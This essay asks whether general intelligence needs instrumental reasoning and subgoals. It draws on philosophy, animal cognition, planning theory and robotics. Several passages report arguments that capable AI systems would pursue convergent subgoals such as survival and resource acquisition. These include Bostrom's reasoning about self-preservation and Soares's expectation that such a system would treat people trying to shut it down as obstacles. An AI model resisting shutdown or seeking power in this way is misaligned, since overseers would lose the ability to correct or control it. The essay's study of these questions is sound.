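# Does general intelligence require instrumental reasoning, and can an agent be effective without instrumental subgoals?

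## What instrumental reasoning is, and what it would mean to lack it

Someone reasons instrumentally when she chooses to pursue something she does not want for its own sake because it will help her get something she does want. People do this so constantly that they rarely notice. Philosophers have discussed it since Aristotle, psychologists look for it in other animals, and computer scientists build machines that do it, or at least behave as if they do. Work in all three fields bears on whether anything could be generally intelligent, in the sense of doing well across many kinds of task, including new ones, without instrumental reasoning.

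An office worker has new headphones sealed in hard plastic that she cannot tear. She considers using her keys, decides that they are too blunt, remembers that a colleague keeps scissors in a drawer, and goes to borrow them. Listening to music is her end, or final goal, because she pursues it for its own sake, at least in this example. Borrowing the scissors is a means to that end. Having them is an instrumental subgoal, a state that she pursues only because it helps her reach a further end. If the drawer is empty, she will give up on the scissors and look for a box cutter, but she will still want to listen to music. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) expects the same asymmetry in any intelligent agent, which will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more but has a reason to keep its final goals.

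Philosophers use "means" broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a means may cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, but it may also be part of the end (playing one measure of a sonata), meet a precondition for it (registering for a conference), or prevent an obstacle to it (getting vaccinated before the school year). A means doesn't have to be certain to work. Whether a state is an end or a subgoal depends on the agent. Most people value their own survival partly for itself, but Bostrom points out that a machine could place no final value on surviving and still have reason to survive, because it can do more for its other goals if it continues to exist.

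### A norm, and behaviour that merely fits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with the definition that someone displays instrumental rationality insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends". This is a fair definition, but it could describe a standard that agents ought to meet, a train of thought inside them, or just behaviour that happens to suit some end. An argument that works for one of these can fail for another.

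As a norm, instrumental rationality roughly requires people to intend the means they believe necessary to their ends, or give up those ends. Suppose the office worker fully intends to listen to her headphones this afternoon and believes she will manage it only if she sets out to get the scissors now, but doesn't set out. Her attitudes do not fit together, whatever the merits of music. Philosophers largely agree that she has violated some requirement, but disagree about which one.

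The requirement is narrower than it looks. The agent's belief has to be about a necessary means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska, and could fly there, is not incoherent in refusing to fly if she plans to go by sea. The agent must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth knows that it will hurt, but she can pull it without intending the pain, whereas she cannot pull it without intending to use her instruments. And the intention has to be necessary now, since a new doctoral student may quite reasonably leave the intention to file her final paperwork for later. With all these conditions in place, real breaches may be rare, as the philosopher Joseph Raz has noted. (Raz also doubts that a breach is anything more than a sign of an agent working badly.)

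A person can meet the norm and still act terribly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what would make a person's attitudes coherent from what she has reason to do. It gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will start it, and so intends to press it. His attitudes are coherent, but it doesn't follow that he ought to press the button. Coherent intentions can also rest on ordinary mistakes. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in a bottle for gin is coherent in intending to mix the petrol with her tonic, but she has no good reason to drink the result.

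An incoherent agent can usually become coherent in more than one way. Imagine a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Many philosophers think the norm allows him to intend the murder, revise the belief, or stop intending to stay in power. Because he can give up that end, the norm does not require him to kill. *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a supplementary article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the objection that these options do not seem equivalent. Dropping the belief seems less rational than the other two, and giving up the end may look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

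The objection has some force, but if giving up an end is allowed at all, an agent could satisfy the norm without ever adopting a subgoal, by abandoning every end it could not reach in one step. Such an agent would be coherent but nearly useless. So the norm alone cannot settle whether an effective agent needs subgoals or what must happen inside that agent.

At the other extreme, some writers call any behaviour "rational" if it serves an end efficiently, whatever produces it. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, describe several such notions from the study of animals. Starlings are rational on one of them because they walk to food that is very close and fly to food that is further away, which gives them the most energy for their effort. Melis and Monsó object that these notions are far too broad. One could assess the rationality of a digestive system or an institution's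 policies. Plants would qualify if the end is survival. Thermostats would too if it is enough that talk of beliefs and desires helps to describe a thing, which is roughly the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal. Melis and Monsó instead require that the agent's own mental states explain the behaviour. For example, a person catches a ball because she sees where it is and wants to catch it, whereas an account of each muscle on its own would not need to mention what she sees or wants.

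If instrumental reasoning meant only behaviour that suits an agent's ends (the thin sense), every effective agent would have it by definition. Some definitions of intelligence also leave little to investigate. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". That definition is sensible for his purposes, but it makes intelligence without means-end reasoning close to a contradiction. Defining general intelligence by breadth of performance instead leaves open how an agent achieves that performance.

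### The process

Most of the dispute, then, is about means-end reasoning as a process inside an agent. The agent represents its present situation, A, and a goal, G. It also represents a state, M, that does not yet exist and that it does not value in itself. It then acts to bring M about *because* it represents M as affecting whether it gets from A to G. For the office worker, A is the unopened package, G is the music, and M is having the scissors.

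The word "because" rules out cases like a mouse running from the smell of a cat, where the animal responds directly to what it senses, with no M in between. Habits are harder to tell apart from reasoning. Suppose the office worker had fetched scissors at the sight of hard plastic every day for twenty years, and now did so without thinking about what was inside. Someone watching her could not see the difference until something changed. If she is told that the headphones are broken, she will stay in her chair if she was reasoning, but go to the drawer anyway if she was acting purely out of habit. The link between M and G can be tested in the same way. If she learns that the scissors are too blunt to cut plastic, and she is reasoning, she will try something else.

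The definition does not require the agent to know any general law about blades and plastic, only to understand that having the scissors would make the difference here. It does not obviously require language either, as long as the agent can consider a merely possible state without mistaking it for the actual one. But the agent must understand the link between M and G as a fact about the world, and not only as a record of what its own movements have led to in the past. Similarly, a person standing at the tree can see where the pond is relative to the nest if she has a map, but not if she knows only the turns ahead of her.

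### The apple tree and the predator

David Papineau, in *Human Minds*, a paper about what sets human thinking apart from that of other animals, has an example that shows what the process adds. Means-end reasoning cannot be just any way of fitting behaviour to circumstances, he says, since even sea cucumbers have some of those. So he imagines a primate that has two dispositions and nothing more sophisticated:

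- when it is hungry, it shakes apple trees and eats the fruit that falls;
- when a predator threatens it, it throws any apples that are to hand.

Now a predator appears, and the only apples are still in the tree. A person would shake the tree, but the primate does not, because only hunger triggers its shaking. Papineau thinks that its two dispositions already amount to the information that shaking produces apples and that throwing apples repels predators, but the primate cannot combine the two to conclude that shaking the tree would help it repel the predator. In the letters used above, G is the predator's retreat and M is having apples to hand, and nothing in the primate leads it to pursue M for the sake of G.

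The primate could still come to shake the tree without instrumental reasoning. If enough of its ancestors survived because they happened to shake trees when predators came, natural selection would give it a further disposition to shake trees in that situation. It could also learn this disposition within its lifetime if shaking trees was rewarded.

Papineau describes a more interesting route in a footnote. Animals come to want, for their own sake, things that have regularly preceded what they already want, such as a landmark on the way to food. Suppose hunger has in this way given the primate a desire to have apples to hand, and predators come to trigger the same desire. A predator will then set off the desire, which will set off the shaking, and the primate will do just what a reasoner would have done. Papineau counts such combinations as inferences. It is less clear whether they meet the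 definition with A, M and G, because that definition requires M to be a state the agent does not value in itself, and the primate now wants the apples for themselves, at least while the desire lasts. This is probably a borderline case, since the difference between having a subgoal and having acquired another end can be quite small.

The theory of artificial agents has its own vocabulary for these possibilities. A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation, and where relevant each assigned goal, to an action. With *s* for the situation, *g* for the goal and *a* for the action, a policy is a function π such that

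*a* = π(*s*, *g*).

The primate's policy has a bad entry for the situation "predator, tree, no apples". Natural selection or training can correct that entry without changing anything else about the animal.

A *world model* is a representation that predicts, for each state *s* and action *a*, the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. *Planning* means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences at the time of acting. A primate whose world model included both facts about apples could work out what to do when a predator threatened it. It would predict that shaking the tree brings apples to the ground, that throwing them then makes the predator retreat, and that standing still leads to a worse outcome. It would then shake the tree, even though neither it nor any of its ancestors had ever done so under threat.

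A *reactive system* goes from present input to action without considering future states, and Papineau's original primate is nearly one. A *myopic agent* considers only the immediate results of its actions. It may predict the next moment accurately, but apples on the ground do not by themselves make a predator leave, so a myopic primate would see no gain in shaking the tree.

A "policy" is a mapping from situations to actions, so a planner has one too, and it finds each action by running a search when the situation arises. If a system has an excellent policy, its behaviour fits its goals, but it may or may not choose its actions by planning. Farsighted behaviour doesn't prove that a system is looking ahead at that moment either. Many systems that learn by trial and error estimate how much long-run reward will follow each action in each situation, then take the action with the highest estimate.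 After enough encounters with predators, such a system would rate shaking the tree highly. It would be drawing on the results of past experience, much like the primate with the acquired desire, without predicting anything as it acted.

### Scissors and survival

Subgoals differ in how many ends they serve. Finding scissors to open a package is a *local subgoal*, specific to the task at hand. Staying alive, having resources and keeping one's options open are *convergent subgoals*, so called because agents with very different ends would all find them useful. In the best-known formulation of the idea, Bostrom describes instrumental values whose attainment would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The difference between local and convergent subgoals is one of degree, since scissors are useful for other tasks too and money is not much use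 to a castaway.

A state can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that Bostrom's formulation moves from the claim that certain states would help many agents to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad writes that money would certainly help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent may therefore lack a convergent subgoal because it has never noticed that the state would be useful, or because it has noticed but has other ends that count for more.

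The phrase "an agent without instrumental subgoals" is therefore ambiguous. Suppose an office has two robots that open parcels. The cutting robot slits a parcel if its gripper already holds a blade, and otherwise does nothing. The fetching robot will cross the building for scissors, and will ask for the key if the drawer is locked. But it lets people switch it off on the way, and it never stocks up on blades or battery charge for jobs nobody has given it. People use the phrase for both machines. The cutting robot has no subgoals at all, while the fetching robot has many local ones and lacks only the convergent ones.

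It is easy to argue for one of these and claim to have shown the other. Showing that the fetching robot works well would not show that an effective agent can do without means-end reasoning, since the robot relies on it throughout. A proof that no robot could reliably open parcels without going to look for scissors would not settle whether a capable robot must also guard its power switch. People who agree on every definition above still disagree about whether an agent that is good at finding local subgoals will end up with convergent ones as well.

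Answers to whether general intelligence requires instrumental reasoning fall into four groups. Some hold that it does, and the essay *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* calls such reasoning "a core feature of general intelligence". Others think an agent can do without it, because a good enough policy, which evolution or training might supply, could produce capable behaviour with no means-end reasoning at the time of acting. A third group accepts that means-end reasoning is part of intelligence but holds that an intelligent agent must also be able to judge its ends. The fourth group holds that general intelligence does require instrumental reasoning, including local subgoals, but that designers can limit which subgoals an agent adopts and how far it will go in pursuing them.

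## The view that general intelligence requires instrumental reasoning

Many people who think that general intelligence requires instrumental reasoning find this too obvious to need much defence. *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* argues that it is implausible to build useful AI systems that avoid means-end reasoning entirely, because much of what makes AI dangerous also makes it effective, and developers under commercial or military pressure will not adopt ineffective systems. This is a sensible forecast about what people will build, but it assumes that effective systems need means-end reasoning. Some of the more careful arguments for this assumption concern only an agent's behaviour, while others concern what happens inside it.

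### Intelligence as success

The shortest argument starts from the definition of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe a rational agent as one that does the right thing. As a first approximation, they take the right action to be the one that will make the agent most successful. Somebody has to choose the criteria for success. For example, a designer might score a cleaning robot by how much dirt it removes or by how clean the floor stays.

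Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would cover people, dogs, robots and programs alike. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, boiled them down to a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

Here Υ(π) is the intelligence of an agent π, and the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. The terms work as follows:

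- The agent π is any rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, depending on what the agent has done. It contains the goal, in effect, because it determines what earns reward.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1.
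- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments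 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. No program can calculate *K* exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to find a version that could serve as a real test.

The measure ranks simple agents about as one would hope. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it plays one complicated game superbly but can do nothing else. A crude learner that records the reward after each action, and usually repeats the action that brought the most reward, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

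Legg and Hutter then describe a playground slide that defeats the crude learner. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for none. At the top, any action sends it down the slide, which earns 16 times the reward that resting would have earned at that step. All rewards halve at every step to keep the total finite. Over two steps, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. The crude learner considers only the next reward, so it rests, apart from an occasional random climb. An agent that adds up the next two rewards will climb. Being at the top is an instrumental subgoal for this agent, because it earns nothing in itself and the agent goes there in order to slide.

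Legg and Hutter conclude that in environments like this an agent "must plan ahead". But a machine that can only output "climb" does just as well on the slide. It climbs to the top, slides down regardless of its output, and climbs again, without predicting anything. This machine would fail in most other environments, but one can imagine a gigantic table of stored responses that would succeed in them. The philosopher Ned Block had already used such a table, which could hold a conversation by looking up its replies, as an objection to judging intelligence by behaviour. Legg and Hutter accept that a table that succeeded in enough environments would be highly intelligent by their measure, writing that "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient".

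Under definitions like these, a generally intelligent agent is instrumentally rational by stipulation, in the thin sense that its behaviour suits its ends. An agent whose actions seldom brought reward would score low and so would not count as intelligent. But a high score doesn't imply that the agent represents some state M and pursues it for the sake of a goal G. Perhaps no agent of a reasonable size could score well without doing so, but that needs a separate argument, and a recent theorem connecting general agents with world models is one attempt to provide part of it.

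Bostrom includes means-ends reasoning in his definition of intelligence, but he allows that a highly intelligent "optimization process" could be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. He also allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

The agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, which Hutter calls AIXI, does plan. At every step it considers each environment it might be in, weighs them by their simplicity and by how well they fit what has happened so far, works through all the possible futures, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, since it relies on *K* and would need an absurd amount of computation even if *K* were available. It is also an odd kind of instrumental reasoner. It will climb the slide because of what comes afterwards,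 but it compares whole futures and doesn't need to make "being at the top" a goal. Subgoals are useful to agents that can't consider everything.

### What different tasks have in common

An agent with limited resources has to use methods that work for more than one task. *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022), a post on the online forum LessWrong, bases an argument about instrumental goals on this constraint.

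The argument starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all problem-solving methods do equally well when their performance is averaged over all possible tasks. For example, a method that adds correctly will beat one that doesn't on an arithmetic exam that gives a point for each right answer. But the set of all possible tasks also includes an exam that deducts a point for each right answer, so correct addition gains nothing over the two exams combined.

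Nobody lives in a world where all possible tasks are equally common. Getting sums right is useful far more often than getting them wrong, because many different projects include some arithmetic. According to tailcalled, this is the only reason that general intelligence can exist. If tasks had no subtasks in common, each would need its own unique method, and there would be no generally useful abilities for an intelligent agent to have. The same overlap produces convergent subgoals. Many strategies include a step in which the agent gains resources or influence, so just about any highly capable system will be good at gaining them. People will want it to be good at this, too, since an AI that can earn money by itself is more useful than one that can't. (Erik Jenner objected in the comments that some power-seeking may be necessary for impressive work without unlimited power-seeking being so.)

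Another commenter, Logan Zoellner, thought tailcalled had found the wrong reason for general intelligence. The no-free-lunch theorems apply only where the world has no structure, or "maximum entropy" in Zoellner's terms. The actual world has plenty of structure, which a learner that favours simple hypotheses can exploit. Zoellner's example is a program that has to factor large numbers and win at Go. These tasks share no subgoals, and a program running on an abstract computer has no resources to acquire, but a learner that prefers simplicity would still beat one that tried methods without that preference.

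In reply, tailcalled said that "maximum entropy" is mostly another way of saying that there are no common tasks. Games of Go share many subtasks. They all start from the same empty grid, and patterns such as "ladders" (a running capture that zigzags across the board) turn up in many positions. Factoring has no ladders, and people use quite different algorithms for it. Both tasks do need computing power, and people use computers for both. tailcalled suspected that AIXI would do worse than a program that first worked out whether it was playing Go or factoring a number and then did that task.

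That last point is probably true but doesn't help much. The program tailcalled describes switches between two specialised programs, and it would be as useless as Deep Blue at a third task. Zoellner is also right about the no-free-lunch theorems. Legg and Hutter give much the same answer to critics who think these theorems make universal intelligence impossible. They reply that the theorems treat all environments equally, whereas their measure favours simple ones. Looking for simple rules can help even when no task is a step towards any other, as it would for someone continuing a thousand unrelated number sequences.

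One could answer that "find the simplest rule" is itself a subtask that all thousand sequences share. This mostly removes the disagreement, but only by broadening "subtask" to cover any operation that helps more than once. tailcalled accepts this broad usage and counts the matrix multiplications inside a neural network as instrumentally convergent. But a matrix multiplication is part of how an agent works, not a state of the world that the agent seeks in order to reach its end.

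Tailcalled's argument supports the claim that a generally capable agent must have the abilities that many ends require. Papineau's primate has such an ability, since it is good at getting apples to the ground, but it never shakes the tree *in order to* drive a predator away. An agent that is good at common subtasks still needs something to connect them to its ends, which could be means-end reasoning or a large stock of well-chosen dispositions.

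### The cost of searching

For an agent that does choose its actions by search, there is a much stronger case for subgoals. Suppose that a visitor is lost in an enormous building where every room has ten doors leading onward, and that the exit is twelve rooms away. If she has no idea which doors are promising, she may have to consider every route of twelve steps. In general, with *b* options at each step and *d* steps to the goal, the number of routes is about

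*b*^*d*,

which for *b* = 10 and *d* = 12 is 10¹², or a trillion.

Now suppose she knows that the way out passes a fountain after three rooms, a statue after six and a piano after nine. She can look for the fountain first, which means considering at most 10³ = 1,000 routes. From there she looks for the statue, and so on. With *k* evenly spaced subgoals, counting the exit as the last of them, the cost is about

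*k* · *b*^(*d*/*k*),

which for *k* = 4 comes to 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 routes. A computer that checked a million routes a second would need more than eleven days for the full search and four thousandths of a second for the search with subgoals.

The saving is so large because the cost grows exponentially with the length of the search, and subgoals replace one long search with several short ones. It depends on some conditions, however:

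- The agent must know the subgoals or be able to find them cheaply.
- It must be able to reach them in order, each from the one before. A fountain on the far side of a locked door is no help.
- Reaching one subgoal must not undo another that the agent still needs.

The spacing of the landmarks also matters. If all three were in the first three rooms, the visitor would still have to search the other nine blindly, leaving about a billion routes to consider. But her knowledge of the landmarks doesn't have to be very good. If she tried a thousand wrong sets before finding the right one, and considered 4,000 routes for each, she would consider about four million routes in total, which is still 250,000 times fewer than a trillion.

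In Rubik's Cube, the natural subgoals of getting each piece into its proper place interfere with each other. Korf (1985) observed that every known method for solving the small version, with two pieces along each edge, requires the solver to disturb pieces that are already in place. Someone who refused to undo a completed subgoal would get stuck. Korf had a program search for "macro-operators", fixed sequences of moves that it can then treat as single moves. A sequence may disturb a finished piece as long as it puts the piece back by the end. The program still works by subgoals, but it has to learn special methods for reaching them.

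The conditions do often hold, at least in the problems researchers use to compare planning programs. *Width and serialization of classical planning problems* shows that many of these problems are provably easy when the goal is a single fact, such as one package being in one place. The hard problems have goals that combine several facts. The paper uses a blind search, which has no estimate of how close it is to the goal, both to split such a goal into an ordered series of subgoals and to solve each one. This blind planner competes well with one that uses such estimates. So an agent does not always need someone to supply subgoals in advance.

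This argument, unlike the definitional one, concerns the process inside the agent. The visitor represents being at the fountain and walks there only because it is on the way to the exit, as means-end reasoning requires. An agent that has limited computing power and must search for long plans will in practice need subgoals for all but the easiest problems. But the calculation assumes that the agent is searching. A visitor who already knew which door to take in every room would not need to search, although someone or something would have had to learn this first. The subgoals in the calculation are also strictly local, since the visitor can leave the building without owning the fountain.

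### Long projects and wanting

An agent could plan its whole route through an unchanging building before setting off, but most long projects can't be fully planned in advance. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that an agent can succeed in such projects only if it behaves as though it wants something.

Soares was responding to people who were reassured because the language models of the time didn't seem to want much. He pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and thought these were more or less the same fact. A later reviewer of the post notes that this fact would please people worried about AI but disappoint investors hoping for an AI that could found and run a company.

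Soares says a system "wants" an outcome, in what he calls the behaviourist sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He does not mean that the system has a feeling, and he writes that "I make no claim about the AI's internal states". For example, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably begin to talk as if it had a goal.

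Long projects call for this because the world is too large and surprising for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. Soares elsewhere gives the example of a biologist doing a series of experiments. A plan that replaced the biologist would have to say what to do after every possible combination of results. Ten experiments in a row with three possible results each would require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches, and equipment failures would add more. It's much easier to have an agent that looks at each result and works out what to do next. But the agent would not reliably reach its original target if it switched to a different one after every setback.

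Some evidence links adaptability to success on longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* hypothesizes that robust performance on such tasks depends on simpler abilities, including persistence and adaptability. It introduces small tests of these abilities and compares AI agents' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. The paper calls these results preliminary. The correlations fit what Soares says, but they would also appear if some models were just better than others at everything.

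Soares's claim is about behaviour, but it is stronger than the claim that an intelligent agent's actions suit its ends. He also requires the agent to keep pursuing its target when something goes wrong, which is close to the test that separated reasoning from habit in the office worker's case. If an agent coped with thousands of obstacles it had never met before, its behaviour would be hard to explain as a collection of habits, though not impossible, because similar obstacles might call for similar responses, which training could supply.

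The main reply in the LessWrong discussion of Soares's post is that a system can be good at working out how to achieve something without wanting it. Suppose a system gives excellent answers to the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" If it works out how to get Y when someone asks about Y, instead of continuing to steer towards X, its users can change what it "wants" by changing the question. They could then carry out a long project by repeatedly asking for the next action as events unfolded. The whole arrangement wants X in a trivial sense, but arguments that AI is dangerous usually depend on the system having aims that its users can't change so easily. The commenter thinks that much of the force of Soares's case comes from switching between these two meanings of "want".

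Another commenter makes a similar point about chess programs, which Soares had given as an example of wanting. A chess program makes excellent long-term plans on the board. But if its opponent turns the board over or refuses to move its pieces, the program does nothing, because it has no model of the room where the game is taking place. If the program wants to win, then we can infer little about how a system will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something. If it doesn't want to win, then a system can make long-term plans without wanting anything.

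These replies are persuasive against the idea that an agent needs a lasting goal of its own to succeed at long tasks. They are much weaker against the claim that it needs instrumental reasoning, and in a way they support that claim. A system that can say which action would produce the most X, or the most Y, has to work out how actions lead to each outcome, perhaps through several intermediate steps. As one commenter puts it, being able to pursue goals is different from having a goal. The system still does means-end reasoning, but for whatever end the user supplies.

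Defenders of Soares answered that one should look at the whole system. The part that answers questions may have no persistent aim, but the program that keeps consulting it and carrying out its advice may well have one. They also expected pressure to give that program more freedom as projects get harder. Soares himself goes further, and expects a system that can remove obstacles in general to treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle. This claim about convergent subgoals needs further support, which theorems about power-seeking might provide.

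### What an end makes necessary

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches a related conclusion starting from Aristotle's distinction between what must be so because of a thing's nature and what must be so if a certain end is to come about. The second is called hypothetical necessity because it depends on the end. For example, a house requires bricks and beams in a suitable arrangement. A bed must be stable and roughly level if people are going to sleep on it, although nothing in the nature of wood relates to sleeping.

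Fourie argues that AI systems are artefacts like beds, only far more complicated, and that their ends come from outside, through design, training and use. When a system has to serve an end over a long period in a particular environment, some conditions become necessary whether or not anyone thought of them. For instance, if training rewards long-term planning and the system then has to work where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer asked for it.

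Other instrumental-looking behaviour may arise by accident. Aristotle's example of chance is a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet a debtor who repays him. Similarly, a system's training, a user's request and an infrastructure quirk can combine to produce behaviour nobody intended. Since Fourie thinks designers can't eliminate either kind, he concludes that some pursuit of instrumental goals is "constitutive of complex goal-directed artefacts" and that people should manage it rather than try to remove it like a software bug.

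The comparison is flawed because a house needs bricks, but the builder gets them. Likewise, an AI system may need electricity for everything it does, while its operators keep the power on and nothing in the system aims at keeping it on. So even if an end makes some condition necessary, the system may either pursue that condition or merely depend on it. Thorstad made a similar point about convergent subgoals. Fourie presents hypothetical necessity as a form of explanation and "not (yet) a claim about deliberation", and he treats words like "pursuit" as descriptions of how a system functions. His argument therefore supports an expectation about behaviour, mainly in cases where the system has to provide for itself.

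Many useful means are not strictly necessary either. The office worker needed some way of cutting plastic, but a box cutter would have worked as well as scissors. How much an agent needs also depends on its task. Fourie suggests that designers might shorten the planning horizons of AI systems, at least for now, so that they have less need to acquire resources or preserve themselves. The robot that only slits parcels with a blade already in its gripper plans just a second or two ahead and doesn't need to fetch anything.

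## The view that capable behaviour can do without means-end reasoning

A robot that slits parcels only when its gripper already holds a blade needs no subgoals, but it can do little. Some philosophers, psychologists and robot builders think that the same basic design, responding suitably to whatever is present, can produce much more capable behaviour. Few of them deny that people sometimes reason about means, but they think people do so less often than it seems, and that most competent behaviour consists of responses that fit the situation.

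### Acting without thinking first

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that an action is intelligent only if the agent first thinks about how to do it. If that were true, a chef would have to go over a recipe in her head before she could cook well. But going over a recipe well also takes intelligence, since she might dwell on a step that doesn't matter. She would therefore first need to think about how to think about the recipe, and so on forever. So some intelligent acts must have no reasoning before them.

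This argument is hard to fault, but even if not every intelligent act needs prior reasoning, every intelligent agent might still have to reason sometimes. Planning programs avoid the regress because they search by fixed rules and do not plan how to plan. Ryle was also arguing against a separate act of thinking that comes before the deed, and means-end reasoning need not be that. The office worker could do it while getting up to fetch the scissors, without reciting anything to herself.

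The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Martin Heidegger's account of everyday activity, made a broader claim about skill. He and his brother Stuart contrasted learner drivers, who follow explicit rules about when to change gear, with experts, who simply see what the situation calls for and do it. The brothers tested this on the chess master Julio Kaplan, who had to add up numbers read out at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the sums should have left him little attention for analysis.

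That was only one player, and adding numbers may not interfere much with picturing a chessboard, though neural networks that choose moves without searching ahead also play very well. A more serious problem is that chess masters calculate for many minutes when they have time and the position is strange. Dreyfus accepted that experts deliberate in unfamiliar situations. But general intelligence includes doing well at new tasks, so his account of skill leaves out much of what is in dispute.

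### Robots without plans

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to build competent machines that had no plans to consult. He gave his robots several layers of control, each of which connected sensors to motors. One early robot had three:

- the lowest layer moved the robot away from anything its sonar detected nearby;
- the next made it wander, with a new random direction every ten seconds or so;
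- the third made it head for distant places that its sonar had picked out.

A higher layer could influence what a lower one did, but the lower one kept running, so a robot on its way to a far doorway still dodged people.

Another robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and its arm pulled back once the hand had gripped something. Herbert stored no record that it was fetching a can. If somebody put a can in its hand, the arm pulled back just as if the robot had found the can itself.

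In his 1991 essay *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks argued that it is better to use the world as its own model. An internal description of an office goes out of date when someone moves a chair, but a sensor reading doesn't. Brooks allowed partial models of the world. A later history, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, records that he said critics had misread him as ruling out all internal representation. But he rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine. Means-end reasoning needs a represented goal, so his robots lacked it by design.

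Using the world as its own model works poorly for things that are out of sight, like scissors in a closed drawer, and no sensor can detect a state that doesn't exist yet, such as having those scissors in hand. A robot could have a layer that opened drawers whenever it detected hard plastic, but somebody would have to add that layer, and another for the next kind of problem.

### How Pengi plays

Brooks's early robots mostly moved around and avoided things. Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, chose a harder test, an activity that looks as if it needs planning. Their program, Pengi, plays a video game in which the player controls a penguin and bees try to kill it by stinging it or kicking ice cubes at it. The penguin can kill bees only by kicking ice cubes at them. Plans tend to fail because, by the time the penguin gets behind a particular cube, the bee has often flown off or something has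 knocked the cube away.

The part of Pengi that makes decisions consists of several hundred logic gates and has no memory. It receives information from a simulated visual system, which can place a few markers on things on the screen and answer simple questions about them, such as whether two things are in line. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, goes through an attack on a bee:

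1. One marker goes onto the penguin at the start of the game and follows it from then on.
2. A second marker jumps between moving objects near the penguin. When it lands on a bee that is closer than the current target, a third marker moves to that bee, which becomes the new target.
3. A fourth marker tries nearby ice cubes. A cube will do if it is standing still and has a clear path to the bee, unless the bee is closer to it than the penguin is and is heading towards it.
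4. If the penguin is out of line with the cube, the circuit moves it into line. If it is in line but not yet next to the cube, the circuit moves it closer. If it is next to the cube, it kicks.

Pengi keeps checking all these conditions, many of them at once, and does whatever they call for at that moment, rather than working through stages in a stored program. If the bee moves out of line, Pengi stops attacking it. If a more dangerous bee turns up, Pengi deals with that one and may then resume the first attack halfway through, because the screen still shows the penguin beside a suitable cube.

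Pengi also doesn't keep a list of individual bees. Its circuits respond to roles such as "the bee I am attacking", which any bee can fill. This lets Pengi be much simpler, since what it should do about a bee depends on where the bee is, not on which bee it is.

Pengi's best trick lets it attack a bee that isn't in line with any cube. It kicks one cube so that it slides into another and stops in line with the bee. Then it goes behind the first cube and kicks it again. Pengi makes the second kick because it detects a cube in line with a bee, and it would do the same if the cube had got there by accident, whereas a conventional planning program would make the kick because it was the next step in its plan.

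The first kick is harder to explain without means-end reasoning. It doesn't hurt the bee, and its only use is to move a cube to where a later kick will hurt the bee. Before making the first kick, Pengi uses its visual system to trace where the cube would slide and what would stop it. Agre calls this visualising and concedes that the line between visualising and simulating the future is not clear-cut. He also writes that the trick is "one of the routines we foresaw" when building the circuits. So Pengi does something like predicting M, a cube in line with the bee, but its designers had already worked out why M is useful.

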